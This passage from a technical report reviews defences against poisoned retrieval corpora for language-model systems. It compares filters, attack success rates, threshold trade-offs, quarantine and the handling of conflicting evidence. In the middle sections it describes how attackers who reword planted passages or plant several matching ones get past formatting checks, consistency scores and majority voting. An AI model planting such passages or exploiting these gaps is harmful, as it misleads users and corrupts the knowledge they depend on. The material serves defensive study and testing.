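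Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, objected that clustering alone also removes useful passages. They added a second test, in which a language model extracts the people and things in a passage, its purpose and the relations it describes. The model then compares this outline with outlines of ten documents that the researchers had checked by hand. The filter removes a passage only if it both lies very close to the centre of a cluster and has an outline unlike the trusted ones. (The printed formula for the cluster test has the inequality the other way round, so a builder should follow the description.)

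Si and colleagues place this stage before the final retrieval. Running it on a whole corpus would take at least one language model call per passage, so a large system would have to limit it to a shortlist. In the next stage, the model checks each retrieved passage against the question, the other passages and its own knowledge. It then answers from the passages it rates as trustworthy.

The table gives attack success rates on HotpotQA at two levels of planting, probably one and five planted passages per question.

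| Answering model | No filter, 20% / 100% | TrustRAG, 20% / 100% | SeCon-RAG, 20% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 58.0% / 98.2% | 14.5% / 3.6% | 4.5% / 3.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 65.5% / 98.2% | 26.4% / 2.7% | 21.8% / 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 96.4% | 19.1% / 3.0% | 18.4% / 10.9% |
| GPT-4o | 30.5% / 81.8% | 6.4% / 2.7% | 5.5% / 2.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.4% / 89.1% | 10.0% / 2.7% | 5.5% / 8.0% |

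With every model, TrustRAG did worse against the lighter attack. Its clustering, like CleanBase, has little to detect when the attacker plants only one passage.

At the higher level, GPT-4o with SeCon-RAG still answered 84% of the questions correctly. If nearly all the retrieved passages were planted, most of those answers must have come from the model's own knowledge. The results without the final conflict check also suggest this. When Si and colleagues removed that check from the Mistral system, attack success on HotpotQA at the 100% level rose from 8% to 56%. Removing the first stage instead raised it only to 25%.

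This works for well-known facts about songs and sports, but the model's knowledge is as unreliable for judging private or recent information here as it is in offline cleaning.

### Layers, and attackers who adapt

A builder might combine several filters if each has a different weakness. Mohanty and colleagues did this in TriShieldRAG, which checks each new document, the retrieved passages and the answer. Together, these checks cut the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% on NQ and from 89% to 10% on HotpotQA.

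Nearly all of that protection came from the first check, which reacted to a feature of the test passages' formatting. When Mohanty and colleagues changed the formatting but kept the false text, all 500 planted documents passed. The attack succeeded on 62% of the NQ questions with the full defence and 56% without any defence. On HotpotQA, the figures were 85% and 86%.

The second check, which ranks the retrieved passages by trust, was supposed to compensate. Its trust score gives a weight of 0.45 to the source, 0.35 to the words a passage shares with the other retrieved passages, and 0.20 to its relevance. But planted passages repeat the same claim and often share more words than true ones do. The planted documents also carried a label that lowered their source score, which a real attacker would be unlikely to include.

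Mohanty and colleagues found that planted passages began to look more consistent than true ones when they made up 21% of the retrieved set on NQ, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. They had expected this to happen only above 50%. MS MARCO passages are short web extracts full of stock phrases, so the true ones also resemble each other. A corpus owner therefore can't assume that a filter based on shared wording is safe whenever planted passages make up less than half of the retrieved set.

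Search speed also affects this limit, because a fast approximate index can miss true passages while still finding the planted ones. At the fastest setting tested, one planted passage among five had an effective share of about 26%, which is already above the tipping point for NQ.

The third check accepts an answer if at least two of its three language models give it, but all three read the same passages and often repeated the mistake. The next table shows the results on NQ after the planted documents had passed the first check. Agreement is the average share of models that gave the most common answer.

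| Planted passages among the five | Attack success | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models' answers agreed most when every passage was false. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that answering from each passage separately, as RobustRAG does, makes the answers more independent than using models from different companies does. ReliabilityRAG and RADAR also work this way, but it doesn't help if most of the answers come from planted passages.

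*TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes another system with three layers. The first embeds the retrieved passages with a second model, divides them into three clusters and keeps the largest. The second removes passages whose opening words closely match the question. In the third, a language model answers the question without seeing the passages, then removes any that strongly contradict its answer. If the model is unsure, it keeps the passage.

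With 50 retrieved passages, the first two layers cut the success rate of the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3% on NQ, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS MARCO. The word-matching layer alone cut the rate to 4% on NQ, so a simple feature of the test passages again made them detectable.

When the attacker reworded that feature, the second layer removed almost nothing. Attack success on NQ was 45% without a defence and 32% with the first two layers. Adding the third lowered attack success to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. This result is better than TriShieldRAG's against its own adapting attacker, probably because the third layer brings in knowledge from outside the retrieved passages. The attacker did not know the clustering model or the other settings, and Bin Munir and colleagues have not yet tested an attacker who does.

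As expected, the third layer made no judgment on ten questions about events after the model's training. It removed none of the 50 valid passages, but the other two layers had to catch the planted ones.

TRIS needs a fairly long list of passages. When the system retrieved only five, the attack succeeded 85 to 93% of the time despite the filter. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering. Another possible cause is a safety rule that restores all the passages if the filter would remove every one. Five planted passages can fill a list of five, so the rule could restore them all.

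### How long the user waits

Most of these filters need extra language model calls, and the delay depends heavily on how a system runs them. These are the times per question, including the final answer:

| Filter and who timed it | Answering model | Passages | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 10 | 0.17 s | 0.61 s |
| ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 50 | 0.25 s | 1.32 s |
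| ReliabilityRAG, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek | 10 | 2 s | 21 s |
| ReliabilityRAG, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek | 50 | 2 s | 43 s |
| RADAR, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek | 10 | 2 s | 21 s |
| RADAR, Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek | 50 | 2 s | 87 s |

The two timings of ReliabilityRAG differ by a factor of more than 30. Shen and colleagues ran a small model on their own graphics processor and handled the passages in batches. In the DeepSeek tests, ten answers took 20 seconds, or about two seconds each, which suggests the system requested them one after another. Requesting them at the same time should remove much of the delay, but not the cost of the extra calls. Comparing the answers and choosing the passages took well under a second in every case.

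TRIS takes about 0.35 seconds with its first two layers, including the final answer. The third layer adds 16 to 19 seconds, but by default it runs only when the first two disagree, which happened for 21% of the HotpotQA questions. TriShieldRAG makes up to six model calls per question instead of one. SeCon-RAG took 1.06 minutes per batch of NQ questions and TrustRAG took 0.67 minutes, but the delay per question is unknown without the batch size.

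A 20-second delay is acceptable in an assistant that takes minutes to write a research report, but too long for a search engine. A builder could run the slow check only on questions where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, such as those about medicine or money.

### Passing on claims instead of passages

Most of these filters give the model the full text of every passage they keep, so if they miss a planted passage, the model reads all of it. Mohanty and colleagues describe a system called Cordon-MAS that avoids this by dividing the work among three models. The first turns the retrieved documents into structured claims, the second checks the claims against each other, and the third writes the answer from the verified claims. The third model never sees the original text, so a planted passage can't sway it with persuasive wording or a hidden command.

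This is a reasonable objection to relying on a filter alone, but the alternative also has weaknesses. The first model still reads the raw text, so an attacker can try to mislead that model instead. Five planted passages that all name Newton would produce five matching claims, which a check between sources could accept. Extracting claims can also lose a date or a qualification that the final answer needs. The design takes three or four model calls in sequence. Mohanty and colleagues note that nobody has tested it and TriShieldRAG against the attacks each was built to stop.

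Working with claims is more attractive for long answers. A biography may draw on dozens of facts, and a passage with one false date may be right about everything else. ReliabilityRAG can only keep or remove the whole passage. It still helped with short biographies. With a false passage at rank 1, GPT-4o-mini scored 79 out of 100 with the filter and 75 without it. But Shen and colleagues caution that NLI models are trained mainly on pairs of sentences and may not work well for comparing texts of several paragraphs.

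A builder could instead split the passages into claims, link those that support or contradict each other, and let the model use only claims with consistent support from several sources. If too few claims remained, the system could answer from the model's own knowledge or decline to answer. This would preserve the sound parts of a flawed passage, but it would discard true claims that appear in only one source. It would also need many more comparisons, since 20 passages with ten claims each have 19,900 pairs of claims but only 190 pairs of passages.

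## What filtering costs, and what to do with a flagged passage

A corpus cleaner that wrongly deletes a valid passage removes it for every later user, while a question-time filter that wrongly drops the same passage removes it for one user on one question. The corpus owner therefore needs to know how many valid passages a cleaner deletes and whether the rest of the corpus can replace them.

### Why most removals can be mistakes

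Jin and colleagues ran CleanBase, which flags groups of unusually similar passages, on the NQ collection with 500 planted passages among 2,681,468 valid ones. Against the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, it missed 9.6% of the planted passages and flagged 1.8% of the valid ones:

Planted passages removed: 500 × 0.904 = 452

Valid passages removed: 2,681,468 × 0.018 ≈ 48,266

Share of removals that are right: 452 / (452 + 48,266) ≈ 0.93%

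An owner who deleted everything CleanBase flagged would lose about 107 valid passages for each planted one. The false positive rate sounds low, but it applies to over 5,000 times as many passages as the detection rate does. In general, if a share p of the corpus is planted, and the filter flags a share d of the planted passages and a share f of the valid ones, the share of flags that are right is

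pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

On NQ, planted passages make up only 0.019% of the corpus (p). For half of the removals to be right, the share of clean passages wrongly flagged (f) would have to fall to about 0.017%, roughly a hundredth of its actual value, while the filter still caught as many planted passages.

The next table repeats the calculation for all six corpora, with 500 planted passages in each:

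| Corpus | Valid passages | Valid removed | Planted removed | Removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 48,000 | 452 | 0.9% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 209,000 | 495 | 0.2% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 184,000 | 435 | 0.2% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 460 | 478 | 51% |
| ArguAna | 8,674 | 95 | 470 | 83% |
| SciFact | 5,183 | 5 | 500 | 99% |

Results on the small corpora look much better partly because planted passages made up so much of them, almost 9% of SciFact. If somebody had planted only five passages there and CleanBase had caught them all, about half of the passages it removed would still have been valid.

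The number of flags doesn't show whether an attack took place. CleanBase would flag about 48,000 passages on NQ even if nobody had planted any. Rounding makes this worse, because a reported rate of 1.8% could mean anything from 1.75% to 1.85%, a range of about 2,700 passages. A small spot check can also miss an attack. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen flags from the attacked corpus would have a 39% chance of finding no planted passages, and might conclude that the flags were all false alarms.

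### Why answers can stay the same anyway

Jin and colleagues also asked up to 500 questions per corpus that no attacker had targeted, with no planted passages present. A hit means that at least one right document was among the five retrieved. The answer score is the cosine similarity between the model's reply and a reference answer, times 100. These are averages over the six corpora:

| Filter | Hits | Answer score |
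|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 74.7 |
| CleanBase | 65.7% | 75.1 |
| PromptGuard | 60.3% | 73.4 |
| TrustRAG | 55.4% | 69.0 |

On NQ, the hit rate was 52.2% both before and after CleanBase removed 48,000 passages. Jin and colleagues attribute this to other documents repeating most of the facts in the removed passages.

The test was also unlikely to reveal much damage, because the 500 NQ questions depend on perhaps a few hundred of the 2.68 million documents. If CleanBase had deleted 1.8% of the corpus at random, it would have lost about five of the 261 hits. Hits can even rise when a filter deletes a lot of valid text. PromptGuard, which checks passages one at a time for malicious wording, flagged 36% of the valid documents in FEVER, and the hit rate rose from 72.8% to 77.0%, presumably because there were fewer documents to fill the five places.

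TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved passages and then checks them against the model's own knowledge, lost far more hits. It chooses among passages on one subject, which naturally resemble each other, and Jin and colleagues found that it often discards highly relevant ones. However, a discarded passage is lost only for that question, and the white-box PoisonedRAG attack succeeded less often against TrustRAG (10.7% of the time) than against CleanBase (29.5%).

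Repeating a fact across several passages protects it less against CleanBase's errors than against random ones. If a filter had an independent 1.8% chance of wrongly removing each passage, the chance of losing all three passages that state a fact would be about six in a million. But CleanBase flags every member of a group, so three near-identical passages can disappear together. The fact then stays in the corpus only if a passage with different wording also contains it.

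CleanBase is fairly unlikely to remove a lone passage on an obscure subject, because the passage has no close neighbours. It is probably more likely to remove entries that follow a template. For example, an encyclopedia's articles on the villages of one district may look almost the same, yet each may be the only source for its village's population. A filter based on majority agreement instead removes a lone passage that contradicts several others.

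Company collections often have little redundancy. A filter that flagged 1.8% of 5,000 documents would remove 90. If one of those was the only current statement of the parental leave rules, the assistant would either be unable to answer or would answer from an old draft that the filter had left in place.

### Testing the passages that were removed

A better test asks about the documents a filter removes. Jin and colleagues pooled the valid documents that CleanBase, PromptGuard and DataSentinel had wrongly flagged, and sampled up to 500 from each corpus. GPT-4o-mini wrote one question from each document. Recall is the share of questions for which the system retrieved the original document:

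| Filter | Recall | Answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 83.4 |
| CleanBase | 85.0% | 82.8 |
| TrustRAG | 64.1% | 74.8 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 73.8 |

This test is fairer than the one on ordinary questions because it measures retrieval where the damage occurs. CleanBase lowered the hit rate by only 0.3 points in the earlier test, but it lowers recall by 8.8 points here. TrustRAG's loss of almost 30 points is especially striking because nobody chose these documents for being ones that TrustRAG discards.

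Even so, the pool makes CleanBase's recall look better than it should. PromptGuard flagged far more valid documents than CleanBase did, so most of the pool consists of documents that PromptGuard wrongly flagged and CleanBase kept. The effect is easy to see on SciFact, where the pool was small. CleanBase's recall there fell from 100% to 78.3%, which fits a pool of 23 documents of which CleanBase had removed five and kept 18. Recall on only the documents CleanBase removed would be zero, because a search can't return a deleted document.

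Whether users would notice depends on the answers, and the answer score is a poor measure of their accuracy because it uses cosine similarity. A reply with the wrong year can score almost the same as the right one. With PromptGuard, the system failed to retrieve the original document for nine questions in ten, yet the answer score fell only from 83.4 to 73.8. Other documents may have supplied many of the facts, or many wrong answers may have scored well.

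An owner can run a stricter version by sampling only passages they removed, asking about one specific detail in each, and marking each answer right or wrong before and after cleaning. If 30 answers from 300 sampled passages went from right to wrong, about 10% of the removed passages had supplied something that the rest of the corpus didn't. For 48,000 removals, that would be roughly 4,800 passages worth restoring.

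### Which valid passages are most at risk

A filter that favors the majority view may remove a recent correction, such as the first page with the new US standard deduction, because it contradicts all the older pages. It may remove minority findings in science for the same reason. Facts tied to a date are also at risk of being removed if the date is missing.

In ordinary search results, such cases seem to be far more common than false statements. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine web search results each. Two annotators with linguistic training labelled how the results differed, and a third reviewed the labels. The results differed for 297 of the questions. The first three columns below come from the study, and the last is what its definitions imply for a corpus owner.

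| Kind of difference | Cases | What a good answer does | What to do with the passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary information | 115 | Combines the answers | Keep them all |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 115 | Describes the disagreement neutrally | Keep them all |
| Outdated information | 62 | Gives the latest figure | Keep the old ones with an end date, or rank them lower |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignores the false source | Quarantine or delete the false one |

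Whether public transport is faster than driving depends on the city, so articles that give opposite answers can both be right. Studies disagree about fasting for people with diabetes. Three pages gave the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage as 35, 37 and 38 because they were published at different times. Only five of the 297 cases involved a source that was probably just wrong.

These proportions don't describe every corpus. Cattan and colleagues chose questions that were likely to produce differences, and they suggest that search engines rank misleading pages lower. A collection under attack would contain more false passages. Still, deleting one side of every difference would have removed useful information in most of these cases.

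Models can't yet sort the cases reliably enough to decide what to delete. Cattan and colleagues asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to name the kind of difference, and they were right 53% to 65% of the time. People can also make mistakes if they see only an extract. Search extracts about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles showed that these dates belonged to different events in the company's history. A reviewer therefore needs to see the whole document alongside the flagged passage.

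### Choosing a threshold

Suppose a filter gives each passage a suspicion score, and a corpus has a million valid passages with an average score of 30 and 500 planted ones with an average of 60. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10, moving the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Valid flagged | Planted caught | Planted missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
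| 40 | 158,655 | 489 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 50 | 22,750 | 421 | 79 | 1.8% |
| 60 | 1,350 | 250 | 250 | 16% |
| 70 | 32 | 79 | 421 | 71% |

As the threshold drops, the filter removes many more valid passages for each additional planted one it catches. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 50 catches 171 more planted passages but also removes 21,400 valid ones, or 125 for each planted passage. Lowering it again to 40 catches only 68 more and removes about 2,000 valid passages for each. The first step makes sense if one planted passage does more than 125 times as much harm as one missing valid passage. A passage with a false drug dose could do that much harm, but one that names the wrong songwriter probably wouldn't.

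Owners who set a threshold on test data should correct for how common planted passages are in their own corpus. If half of the test passages are planted, about 97% of the flags at a threshold of 50 would be correct, but at the same threshold less than 2% of the flags are correct in the corpus above.

The best setting also depends on the attack. Jin and colleagues tested the stricter version of CleanBase, which keeps only mutual links between neighbours. On NQ, it lowered the false positive rate from 1.8% to 1.5%, which would save about 8,000 valid passages. The share of planted passages missed stayed at 9.6% against black-box PoisonedRAG, but rose from 4.6% to 9.0% against one set of planted commands and from zero to 20% against the simplest command attack. An owner who tuned the cleaner on PoisonedRAG alone would have chosen the stricter version without seeing that it missed more planted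 commands.

An owner can also use two thresholds. In the example above, the system could hold back the 111 passages with scores over 70 straight away and send the 1,489 with scores between 60 and 70 to a person. At two minutes each, the person's review would take about 50 hours.

### Quarantine and lower ranking

Quarantine takes a flagged passage out of the live index but keeps it, along with the reason for the flag, until someone decides what to do with it. Users lose the passage as they would if it were deleted, but the owner can restore it if the flag was wrong. However, someone has to read each flagged passage, and at one minute each, the 48,700 that CleanBase flagged on NQ would take one person about 20 working weeks.

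CleanBase flags passages in groups of at least three, so reviewers can save time by judging a whole group at once. They can also start with the passages that people's questions retrieve. The system could leave flagged passages in the index and, when a question retrieves one, withhold it and add it to the review queue. Most passages in a large corpus are seldom retrieved, so the amount of review would depend on use rather than corpus size.

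Ranking a flagged passage lower is milder than removing it. Suppose the passage has a similarity of 0.84 to the question, and the system multiplies the scores of flagged passages by 0.9, which lowers its score to 0.756. If the model receives only the top five passages and five others score 0.78 or more, the flagged one is left out. If the next best passage scores 0.70, the flagged one still comes first.

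Ranking a flagged passage lower instead of removing it keeps a valid passage available when it is the only source on its subject. It also keeps planted passages available, and a single one that reaches the model can be enough to change the answer. Lower ranking therefore suits outdated versions and doubtful sources better than suspected sabotage. It doesn't protect against a passage with a hidden command, which the owner should keep away from the model entirely.

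### Letting the model see both sides

If the disagreement is real, the owner can keep both passages and rely on the model to explain it. Cattan and colleagues tested how well models do this by giving them all the search results for each question. With an ordinary prompt, the models responded appropriately to 59 to 68% of the questions. The next table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode on. In the middle column, the model named the kind of difference before answering. In the last column, the researchers told it the correct kind of difference.

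| Kind of difference | Ordinary prompt | Model names the kind first | Correct kind given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged the replies, including its own, and its judgments matched human ones on 89% of a sample of 100. The extra step greatly improved replies about disagreements of opinion, where the model had often given only one view, but slightly worsened answers when the sources agreed. It hardly helped with outdated or false information, and even when the model was given the correct kind of conflict, one reply in five was still wrong.

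One failure shows why false passages don't belong in an answer that presents both sides. The question was when the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break* came out. The season ran from 4 April to 30 May 2017, but one source gave the end date as the release date. A reply gave 4 April as the premiere date and 30 May as the release date. It included the right date and cited its sources, but it also repeated the error.

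Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, set a harder task called RAMDocs, in which a question can have several right answers and some false ones. For example, Michael Jordan the basketball player was born in 1963 and Michael Jordan the professor in 1956, while a false document gives 1998. The 500 questions have 2.2 right answers on average and come with five or six documents, one or two of them false or irrelevant. A reply is correct only if it includes every right answer and no false one.

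With all the documents in one prompt, Llama 3.3 answered 32.6% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o-mini 25.0% and Qwen 2.5 20.6%. Wang and colleagues then tried MADAM-RAG, in which a separate copy of the model reads each document and answers from it. Another copy summarises the answers, and the first copies can use the summary to revise theirs, for up to three rounds. This raised the scores to 34.4%, 28.0% and 26.4%. These gains are small for a method that can take 21 model calls to answer a question from six documents.

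In a smaller test with Llama 3.3, each of two right answers had one supporting document. Adding up to three documents for a false answer reduced the single prompt's accuracy by 46%. MADAM-RAG was still more accurate, but its accuracy also fell, so showing the model all sides doesn't replace filtering.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test without the false documents, in which one correct answer had up to three supporting documents and the other had only one. The accuracy of the single prompt fell by as much as 8%, because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support. So a model can omit a minority finding even when filtering has left it in the corpus.

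*X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a follow-up on mixed Chinese and English documents, shows how much such results depend on the test texts. Its multi-step method beat a single model call on the original documents, but a program with fixed rules scored perfectly on them, which revealed that the documents followed templates. On more natural texts, the method did worse than a single call. The errors came from extracting the answer from each document, since a version given the correct extractions still made no mistakes.

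The models tested in 2025 are now old, and current ones may handle conflicts better when prompted about them. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found with legal files that current models don't reliably do so unprompted. An owner who keeps conflicting passages should therefore label them in the prompt, for example with their dates and a note that they conflict.

### Making sure a removed passage is gone

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, released its latest list of the ten main risks for language-model applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists data and model poisoning fifth and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth.

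The earlier edition's entry on embeddings, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, recommends accepting data only from verified sources, auditing the knowledge base regularly and keeping retrieval logs that nobody can alter. It also recommends text extraction tools that detect hidden content, such as white text on a white page. This advice is sensible but general, with no acceptable error rates and no guidance on valid documents that an audit wrongly flags.

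Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染* ("Data poisoning and knowledge base contamination"), describes the 2026 entry on poisoning as covering every stage from taking data in to storing it and training on it. Eric also ran a small test of what happens after an owner withdraws a document. In the test, an approved refund policy allowed 30 days. An outside editor changed it to 180 days without review, and the system rebuilt its searchable corpus from the new version. The owner then withdrew that version.

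In all five runs after the withdrawal, the system still retrieved the 180-day policy and put it in the model's prompt. It stopped only after another rebuild, again in all five runs. This is more a demonstration than an experiment, because a search that reads an old copy is bound to find old text. But the mistake is easy to make in practice, since the administrator's screen shows that the document is gone. A failed rebuild, a blocked queue or a cache that expires too slowly can have the same effect.

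After removing a passage, the owner should check each place that might hold a copy:

1. Mark the source version as withdrawn, so that the next import doesn't bring it back.
2. Delete its passages and embeddings from every index, including keyword indexes and backup servers, or rebuild the indexes.
3. Clear stored answers, summaries and extracted facts that came from it. A system like RADAR, which remembers its previous answer, needs this too.
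4. Ask a question that used to retrieve the passage, and look at the retrieved text itself. The model may give the right answer even if the passage is still there.

A removal log lets the corpus owner reverse mistakes. It should contain the passage and its source, the score and threshold, any passage it conflicted with, and who made the decision. If a removal was right, the owner can use the log to find other documents from the same source. The log must be stored where the retriever doesn't search.

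The owner should also record the passages that a reviewer has cleared, so the next run doesn't remove them again. CleanBase sets its cut-off from the similarities in the current corpus, so once it has removed the tightest groups, a second run would probably flag others. Nobody seems to have measured this. If each monthly run deleted 1.8% of the remaining valid passages, the corpus would lose almost 20% of them in a year.

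The last step is to repeat the test with known false passages in a copy of the corpus after each change to the cleaner, the embedding model or the threshold. The test set should include single passages, reworded groups and passages with one changed number, because different methods miss different kinds. If a cleaner catches all 30 test passages of one kind, its true miss rate for that kind could still be as high as about 10%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 300 out of 300, the limit falls to about 1%.
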